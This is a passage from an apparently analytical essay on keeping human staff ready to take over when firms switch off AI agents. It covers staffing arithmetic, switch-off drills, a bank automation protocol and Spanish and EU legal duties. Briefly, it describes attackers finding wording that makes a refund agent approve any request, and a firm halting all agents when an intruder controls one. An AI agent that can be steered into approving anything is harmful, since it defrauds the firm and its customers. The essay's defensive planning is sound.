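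Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call people a "non-correlated resilience layer", meaning that they don't fail at the same time or in the same way as AI. Their paper cites other work for this claim and doesn't measure it. People's mistakes can also coincide. Clerks who learned from the same outdated manual will wrongly pay the same claims, and clerks who consult the faulty model when they are unsure will repeat its errors. A firm can test this by giving the cases its agent got wrong to the second model and to a few experienced clerks, and counting how many each gets right.

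A firm may also have to stop all its agents at once, more likely because of a security breach than a government order. Governments don't seem to have ordered this so far, since Trump's order concerned one supplier and the AI Kill Switch Act targets particular dangerous systems. If an intruder controls one agent and the firm doesn't know which, the safe course is to block them all, as Microsoft's access policies allow. The reserve agent also stops, leaving the firm with only rules, suspension and people.

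People also have to judge whether the substitute works. Kahn expects a higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, in the first months after a change of model. Staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong will keep checking for its mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Staff with the most elaborate workarounds for the old model have the most to relearn.

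Checking a substitute's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. If checking a contact takes as long as answering it, four people can check 200 of the agent's 8,000 contacts a day. In five days they would find about 20 errors if the substitute mishandles 2 per cent of contacts and about 40 if it mishandles 4 per cent, a large enough gap to tell the two rates apart. But the checkers must be able to do the work themselves, or they will approve wrong answers that sound right. The law also requires a person for some decisions.

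### A test for sorting tasks

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score each role's resilience by adding up three weighted factors, one of which combines the lack of a manual fallback with how long the role's work can stop. In their example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method preserves a human role for resilience only at 0.70 or above, so it would not preserve this one, though the role may still need human supervision for legal reasons. Adding the scores lets favorable results elsewhere offset a missing fallback, which is wrong because the lack of a fallback can stop the work entirely.

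A firm can avoid this by asking three questions about each task in order:

1. **Failure type.** What could make the firm stop this agent, and which substitute would still work after each of those failures?
2. **Harm per hour.** How much damage does the agent do while the firm prepares the substitute? If the total is small, the firm can leave the agent on until the substitute is ready. If it is large, the firm must stop the agent first.
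3. **Tolerable interruption.** If the agent has to stop first, how long can the work wait, and will the substitute be ready by then?

If each likely failure has a substitute that passes, the firm needs people only to check the substitutes. The firm needs a human fallback for any likely failure without such a substitute. That fallback can be cold if either the work or the agent's removal can wait for hiring and training; otherwise it has to be warm.

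A second model may be a poor fallback for an agent that handles refund requests, because an attack that works on the agent might work on both. Attackers who find wording that makes the agent approve anything can send thousands of requests an hour, so the losses have no limit unless the firm caps the daily total, and the firm has to stop the agent at once. Most customers can wait a few days for a refund, so an outage of some hours needs no fallback. For a longer outage, suppose the firm gets 800 requests a day and simple rules can settle 600 of them. The other 200 need a person, and at 50 a day each that takes four people, compared with 16 to handle all 800. The firm should keep four people in practice at handling refunds.

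A payroll agent can do a great deal of harm when the payment file goes to the bank, but almost none for most of the month. The likely failures are applying a wrong tax rule and changing an employee's bank details because of a fraudulent email. A firm that stops the agent three weeks before payday has plenty of time to find another way to run payroll, but on payday it has only hours, because some employees will have rent to pay.

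Payroll software that follows fixed rules is much older than AI agents, and a firm can keep a copy running as a fallback. A cruder fallback is to repeat last month's payments, as long as the payment file is older than the fault. In a firm with 1,000 employees, this might be right for 900. The other 100 would have joined, left or worked different hours, and correcting their pay at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, or about a day and a half for two people. The firm therefore needs two people who know the current rules and can get into the bank's system, but not a department that can calculate everyone's pay by hand.

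**Maintenance of code written mostly by AI** is the hardest of the three. When the firm stops the agent, the software it wrote keeps running, so new features can wait for weeks, but a security flaw that attackers are already using has to be fixed the same day. Another model can often take over, as one did at the Treasury, but the Treasury still had engineers in place to judge its work. A second model trained on much the same public code may overlook the flaw that the first one introduced. Going back to an older version helps only if the flaw is recent.

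People could not take over all of this work, and may never have done it. If the firm has a million lines of code, a careful engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need 3,333 hours to read everything once, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading the 30,000 lines that handle logins and payments would take 100 hours. A few engineers who know that part well could disable whatever is under attack and judge a repair that another model proposes. Senior posts in software development often take 12 to 18 months to fill, according to Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword*. A firm that starts looking for these engineers only when it is attacked will therefore not have them in time.

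## How firms keep people ready to take over

A firm that needs four people for refunds, or a few engineers for its login code, has to keep them able to do the work, even though it may be years before anyone switches the agent off. Several methods can help, but most protect only one or two parts of the fallback, so a firm will usually need a combination.

### Giving people a share of the ordinary work

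The most complete method is to route a fixed share of ordinary contacts, chosen at random, to human staff. This keeps them in practice, and because they need working accounts, a usable interface and a correct manual every day, they soon notice if one of these fails. At the firm with 10,000 contacts a day, a 10 per cent share occupies 20 people and costs $1 million a year at $50,000 each. These people serve customers while they stay in practice, whereas idle standby staff rarely pay for themselves.

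The firm has to choose at random which customer contacts go to people. If people get only the contacts that the agent can't handle, they lose practice with the routine ones, which make up most of what they would have to take over. A random share also lets the firm compare people and the agent on the same kinds of question, which isn't possible with Klarna's published scores.

The method fails if managers, seeing that each cut saves money and does no visible harm, reduce the share of customers served by staff at each budget round, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2. It also fails if staff paste customers' questions into an AI model and send back its answers. Customers assigned to staff may wait longer, though the firm can let them choose the AI agent instead.

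Great Circle, a consultancy that helps companies deal with computer failures, similarly recommends that engineers whose routine work AI has taken over occasionally install new software by hand, when a mistake would do little harm.

### Rotating staff between supervising and doing

Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent's supervisors regularly do its work themselves. A firm could set aside one day in five for this, which would preserve the supervisors' know-how and access to the systems.

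The firm needs 12 or 13 people to keep ten supervising at any time. If the agent stops, they can all answer customers, but 13 people can clear only 650 contacts a day. Rotating supervisors therefore doesn't provide enough people on its own for high-volume work. It suits work with few cases and difficult decisions, such as pricing factory insurance. It usually fails because managers cancel the practice day whenever the team is busy.

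Esko Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, two of the researchers who studied AccComp, suggested lighter checks in their interview with Athow. A firm could regularly ask staff to justify the system's outputs, or require them to show at set points that they understand what it has done. These checks take less time than a day's practice and should reveal people who approve everything without reading it. But a supervisor may be able to explain why a refund was right and still be slow at working one out, so the checks do more to preserve judgment than the capacity to do the work.

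### Contractors and on-demand staff

A surge clause requires a contractor to supply extra staff at short notice. An on-demand pool, like the one Klarna began with two people, is a group of individuals who can log in when the firm needs them. Both keep staff hours available. The firm pays a retainer or provides a little regular work, which should cost much less than full wages because these people earn most of their income elsewhere.

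A contractor's clients may all need its standby staff on the same day. Suppose a contractor has 500 standby staff and has promised 100 each to 20 clients. It can handle one client's emergency, but if a fault in a widely used AI model affects all 20, each client gets only 25 people if it divides them equally. A client can pay for priority, or ask how many others have been promised the same staff.

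A useful contract clause specifies how many customer contacts the contractor will handle, at what error rate, how soon and for how long. It should also stop the contractor from answering customers with the model that has just failed, and let the firm call in the contractor's staff once a year as a test. Those staff still need accounts on the firm's systems and some knowledge of its products. The simplest way to maintain both is to send the contractor a small, steady share of the work.

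### Keeping a few experts as trainers

A firm can let most of a team go and keep a few experienced people to train replacements later. This preserves know-how cheaply, but staff can't take over from the AI agents quickly because the firm must first find and train recruits. Four experts who each teach 15 people at a time would need three four-week courses to train 160 recruits, and they would answer few customers during those 12 weeks.

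AccComp had one such expert, who resigned. Two is a safer minimum, and they should not both be close to retirement. They also have to keep handling real cases, or they will teach the job as it was when they last did it. Regular workshops on unusual cases, which Ruissalo suggests, would help spread their knowledge and would take each participant a few hours a month.

### Keeping manuals, screens and accounts current

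The easiest part of a fallback to preserve is the material people work with. Firms can keep written instructions mostly up to date by requiring anyone who changes the agent's instructions to make the same change in the manual. If the insurer raises the customer's share of a windscreen bill to £100, both documents change on the same day. Once a quarter, someone who did not write the manual should use it to settle ten old claims and report every step that no longer works.

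Unused accounts are a security risk, so the firm can keep them locked and give two managers the power to unlock them. The managers should try unlocking them regularly. The firm also needs a daily copy of open cases that people can read, stored where the agent can't alter it.

Software licences for 100 people at $50 a month each would cost a firm $60,000 a year, far less than keeping even a small team idle. The low price is also this method's weakness, because a firm can present its manual and locked accounts as proof of a fallback when it has nobody to use them.

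### Delaying job cuts

A firm can also keep the whole team until the agent has worked through a full business cycle. For an insurer, that means at least one winter of storms and one round of renewals. For a tax adviser it means a filing season, and for a shop a Christmas season. The team can still take over from the agent during this time, as long as its members keep doing some of the work.

Keeping staff on is the most expensive method. Employing 160 people for an extra year at $50,000 each costs $8 million. A firm can reduce the cost by not replacing people who leave. If 3 per cent leave each month, a team of 200 shrinks to about 139 in a year without layoffs, but the firm can't choose who goes, and people who expect to lose their jobs may leave faster.

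After a year without a bad storm, an insurer may overestimate its agent, because the agent has not yet faced the situation that matters most. The supplier may also replace the underlying model halfway through the year, which leaves the firm with half a year's experience of each model.

### Documented practice and advice

Few of these methods have a documented history with AI agents.

| Method | Closest documented case |
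|---|---|
| Share of ordinary work | People answered about a third of Klarna's inquiries in 2025, though not a random third |
| Rotation | None known |
| On-demand pool | Klarna's pilot, which it set up to improve service |
| Surge clause | None known for AI agents |
| Experts as trainers | Ford's experienced specialists trained younger colleagues while its AI stayed on |
| Current records | Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde printed its orders every Monday |
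| Delayed job cuts | Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs |
| Switch-off drill | The Vermont hospital practised working without electronic records |

None of these organisations was preparing people to replace an AI agent.

Gartner advises firms to keep manual checks as a backup, retain senior staff, and have employees practise core skills through simulations, rotations and shadowing. Great Circle recommends exercises in which engineers investigate a fault with their AI tools switched off. Both sell advice to companies, and neither gives results from a firm that has tried these methods. The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have published what the methods cost or how much fallback capacity they preserve.

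Even a long list of safeguards can omit preparation for working without AI. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a portfolio of 119 measures that an EU-funded project developed with academic, policy and industry partners. One measure is to let people pause, override or reverse automated decisions. Eight others address over-reliance and the loss of skills, for example by training users and reassessing how much they rely on the system as it grows. None involves practising work without the AI or keeping reserve staff. The portfolio is not meant to be exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence of what firms do.

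### How far 20 people can stretch

Suppose the firm with 10,000 contacts a day has 20 people handle 10 per cent of them and the agent handle the other 9,000. When the firm switches the agent off, those 20 people can work longer hours, and colleagues who recently did the job can join them.

| Source of cover | Assumption | Contacts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Regular team | 20 people, 50 contacts each | 1,000 |
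| Overtime | The regular team works 20 per cent longer | 200 |
| Reassigned colleagues | 60 people who did the job within the past year, 40 contacts each | 2,400 |
| Total | | 3,600 |

The firm can then answer 36 per cent of its customers, so it has to decide who can wait. Suppose 4,000 contacts a day are urgent, such as stolen cards and locked accounts. The firm would be unable to answer 400 of them, and reassigning ten more colleagues would close the gap.

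The other 6,000 contacts a day go into a queue. If each can wait ten days, the firm can manage this way for ten days. On day 11 the contacts from day 1 fall due, and the firm again has 10,000 contacts a day to answer but only enough people to clear 4,000. A repaired agent could work through the 60,000 waiting contacts quickly, but if the repair takes 20 days, the firm starts missing deadlines halfway through it.

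The firm can get much more cover from the same 10 per cent if it spreads the work over more people. It could have 100 people who each answer contacts one day in five and spend the other four in sales, billing or training, instead of 20 who answer contacts all week. On a normal day 20 people would answer customers, as before. In an emergency all 100 could do so, and they would clear 5,000 contacts a day.

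Working normal hours, 100 people can clear the 4,000 urgent contacts and 1,000 of the others each day, which extends the cover from ten days to 12. If they all work 20 per cent longer, they clear 6,000 a day and the cover lasts 15 days. To get through a 20-day repair, the firm must clear 7,000 a day, which takes 117 people working the longer hours.

The larger group costs more to train and needs more licences. During the emergency, 80 people also leave their usual work, which costs $16,000 a day if each person's work is worth $200 a day. All these figures count people at work on a given day. To cover weekends, holidays and sickness, a firm that answers customers every day of the year needs about 60 per cent more people on its payroll.

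The estimate depends most on the share of contacts that can't wait. If 6,000 a day are urgent, the 100 people can answer them only by working overtime every day, and the other 4,000 all go into the queue. A firm can measure this share in advance by having experienced staff sort a few hundred recent contacts by how soon the customer needed an answer.

### A switch-off drill

The speeds in this example are guesses until the firm turns the agent off and measures them. Airlines and hospitals have practised for the loss of their automation for years, and a firm can use methods from both.

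Great Circle describes aviation's remedy as frequent, mandatory training in the skills that pilots no longer use when flight is automated. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, such as when the workload is low. Pilots practise dangerous situations in simulators. An office can divide practice the same way. Staff can answer real customers without the AI agent on a quiet afternoon, and practise risky tasks, such as large payments, on copies of old cases, where a mistake does no harm.

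Encouraging people to practise is not always enough, as few of the pilots Casner studied ever practised with all the aids off. Those pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight than handling the controls, so an office drill should include awkward cases and shift handovers as well as simple questions.

The Vermont hospital had practised for an outage lasting hours, but then faced one that lasted four weeks. A drill should therefore last long enough for a queue to form.

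Before its drill, the firm with 100 trained people could write down that it expects them to start within an hour, clear 5,000 contacts a day with no more than 3 per cent errors, and keep going for 12 days. If managers write this down afterwards, they will be tempted to call whatever happened a success.

The firm limits the test to one region that sends 1,000 contacts a day. It draws ten of the 100 people by lot, because managers who choose the ten themselves will tend to send the best. It tests tasks it could not undo, such as closing accounts, on old cases instead of live ones.

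The firm gives two weeks' notice of the first drill, so that staff can report obvious gaps such as missing accounts. For later drills it announces only the month. If staff know the date, they read the manual the night before, and the firm learns little about how they would manage without warning.

On the day of the drill, an administrator removes the agent's access for that region, just as in a real emergency. If the firm only stopped sending the agent new contacts, nobody would discover that it was also updating the stock list every night. Staff are not allowed to use the same model by another route. One manager has the authority to end the drill if customers are being harmed.

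The drill lasts five working days, and the firm records four measures. The results here are invented.

| Measure | How the firm records it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | From the order to the first contact that a person completes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Share of volume | Average completed each day, out of 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Error rate | Reviewers check 1,000 answers without knowing who wrote them | 3% | 3% |
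| Backlog | Contacts still waiting at the end of day five | 2,500 | 3,000 |

A firm has to review a large sample of answers to tell good work from bad. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, a firm that reviews 1,000 answers will find about 30 errors, give or take ten. If it reviews only 100, it might find anywhere from none to six.

The drill ends when the agent takes over again. Staff enter what they recorded elsewhere during the drill, and they compare the agent's answers with their own for a day or two before it works alone. The hospitals found this stage slow, so the firm should time it too.

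In this drill people cleared 40 contacts a day each, instead of 50. Suppose managers had planned to cut the group from 100 people to 80, because 80 people clearing 50 each could handle the 4,000 urgent contacts. At 40 each, 80 people can handle only 3,200. The firm needs all 100, so managers should not make the cut until a later drill shows a higher speed or the number of urgent contacts falls. They should also hold off if the group fails on errors or starting time, because people who work fast but badly, or start two days late, do not provide the cover the firm needs.

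The drill takes 50 working days of staff time, or about $10,000 at $200 a day, and some customers wait longer than usual. Because only ten people take part, it doesn't test whether the firm has enough licences for all 100 to log in, or whether a manager could keep up with approving 100 people's difficult cases. The firm could test this once a year by having all 100 log in on the same morning and complete one case each. Nobody knows how often office staff need to practise, but the firm can hold drills more often if each one goes worse than the last.

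### Proposals to require a fallback

*When Not to Automate*, the July 2026 protocol for banks by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, asks about fallback at the right time, before a firm automates a role. But it records only whether a manual backup exists, so a firm with written instructions that nobody has read could give the same answer as a firm with 100 practised people.

Whether a role has a manual fallback also has little effect on its resilience score. Under the protocol's formula, the answer changes the score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the loan-approval example, having a fallback would lower the score from 0.61 to 0.51. In another example, staff who sort urgent computer failures have no manual fallback, can tolerate one hour of downtime and support five automated systems. This role scores 0.82, so the protocol keeps it human, and it would still do so if a fallback lowered the score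 to 0.72.

The protocol also measures "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that the firm has automated. It issues a warning at 80 per cent, unless regulation requires a person at some step. In the example, a loan passes through five equal steps. If the firm automates all five, the warning appears. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting, the share is 80 per cent and the warning is waived. But that person gets no practice at checking identity documents or preparing offers, and may not even be able to do the underwriting unaided after only supervising it.

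Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that staff at Santander's AI Lab agreed the protocol's weights among themselves, that a study comparing it with past decisions has no results yet, and that nobody has checked whether two assessors would fill in the form the same way. They also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made based on cost, so they want a named person to approve each change. The protocol would be more useful if it replaced the yes-or-no answer with the volume, error rate, starting time and duration measured in a drill.

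Some people concerned with AI safety would go further and have organisations prove their human fallback before they deploy AI, for instance by running for 72 hours without it. The proposal's strength is that it requires a demonstration, but many offices would take the test too early. When an agent first starts work, the staff who used to do the job are still there, so nearly every firm would pass. A firm is much more likely to fail two years later, so it has to repeat the test, and a further round of job cuts is a good time to do so.

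A single test period would suit few tasks. A firm that passes a 72-hour test can still run out of people to cover the work on day 11, while a payroll team has far less than 72 hours to take over on payday. A rule for all agents would also forbid those that do work people never did, or that another model could safely replace. The case for compulsory proof is strongest where the firm needs a human fallback and a failure would hurt people outside the firm, as in a hospital.

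### Current legal duties

Three European rules are relevant to human fallback, but none requires a firm to show that people could take over an agent's whole workload. Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025, comes closest. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026). The preamble mentions six months to adapt, but the binding provision gives twelve, and El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026) described the period as still running on 20 November.

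Spain's customer service rules (BOE, 2025) cover basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, as well as large companies that sell to consumers in Spain. Firms may use chatbots, but not as the only way for customers to reach them. Customers can ask for a person at any point, and firms must answer 95 per cent of these requests, on average, in under three minutes. They must also have enough trained staff to do this. Most firms must measure their performance every year and hire an accredited auditor to check the figures.

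This requires firms to keep staff, but only enough for the customers who normally ask for a person. If 1,000 of 10,000 customers do so each day, the firm can comply by having enough staff for 1,000. After a switch-off, all 10,000 need a person, and the articles on response times make no exception for a firm that has just stopped its AI. If 5,000 customers a day then waited longer than three minutes, the firm would use up its 5 per cent allowance in about four days, assuming that inspectors judge it on a whole year and that it had no other late answers.

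The law gives firms a reason to keep more people who can take over, but it may also make a firm with too few of them more reluctant to switch off a faulty agent, because the firm could be penalised for doing so. Regulators could remove this side effect by treating emergency switch-offs separately.

Spain's requirements are less strict for banks and insurers. They must make a person available to customers who contact them by telephone or online, but they only have to answer calls as quickly as their technical and human means allow. They must have adequate staff, though the law sets no specific number. The rules on annual measurement and audits do not apply to them.

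Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as a loan through a website. The final text (Council of the EU, 2023) gives consumers dealing with online tools the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before signing the contract, and afterwards in justified cases. According to the preamble, help before signing must be free and available during the firm's business hours. Member states had to apply the rules through their own laws from 19 June 2026, so details can differ between countries. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular financial product, those apply instead.

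The directive requires that consumers actually obtain help, so an unstaffed contact point would not satisfy it. But it sets no maximum waiting time and no minimum number of requests that staff must be able to handle, and the person only has to explain the contract. A lender whose agent processes 1,000 loan applications a day could probably comply with a few knowledgeable staff, even if none of them could process an application by hand.

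The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to have a plan for leaving any outside technology supplier that supports an important function. These plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", according to Unified Compliance, which catalogues regulations. A more detailed EU rule, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires the plan to be realistic and feasible, and to account for long interruptions, failed service and a sudden end to the contract.

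DORA requires a tested exit plan, but the plan doesn't have to involve people, so a bank can comply by arranging to move its agent to another supplier's model. A plan to fall back on 120 clerks is hardly feasible unless the bank can still find them. The plan's timetable may also be too slow for an emergency, because it only has to fit the contract's exit terms, which can allow months. These exit rules cover outside suppliers, so a bank that runs an agent on its own computers, using a downloaded model, may not need an exit plan for it.
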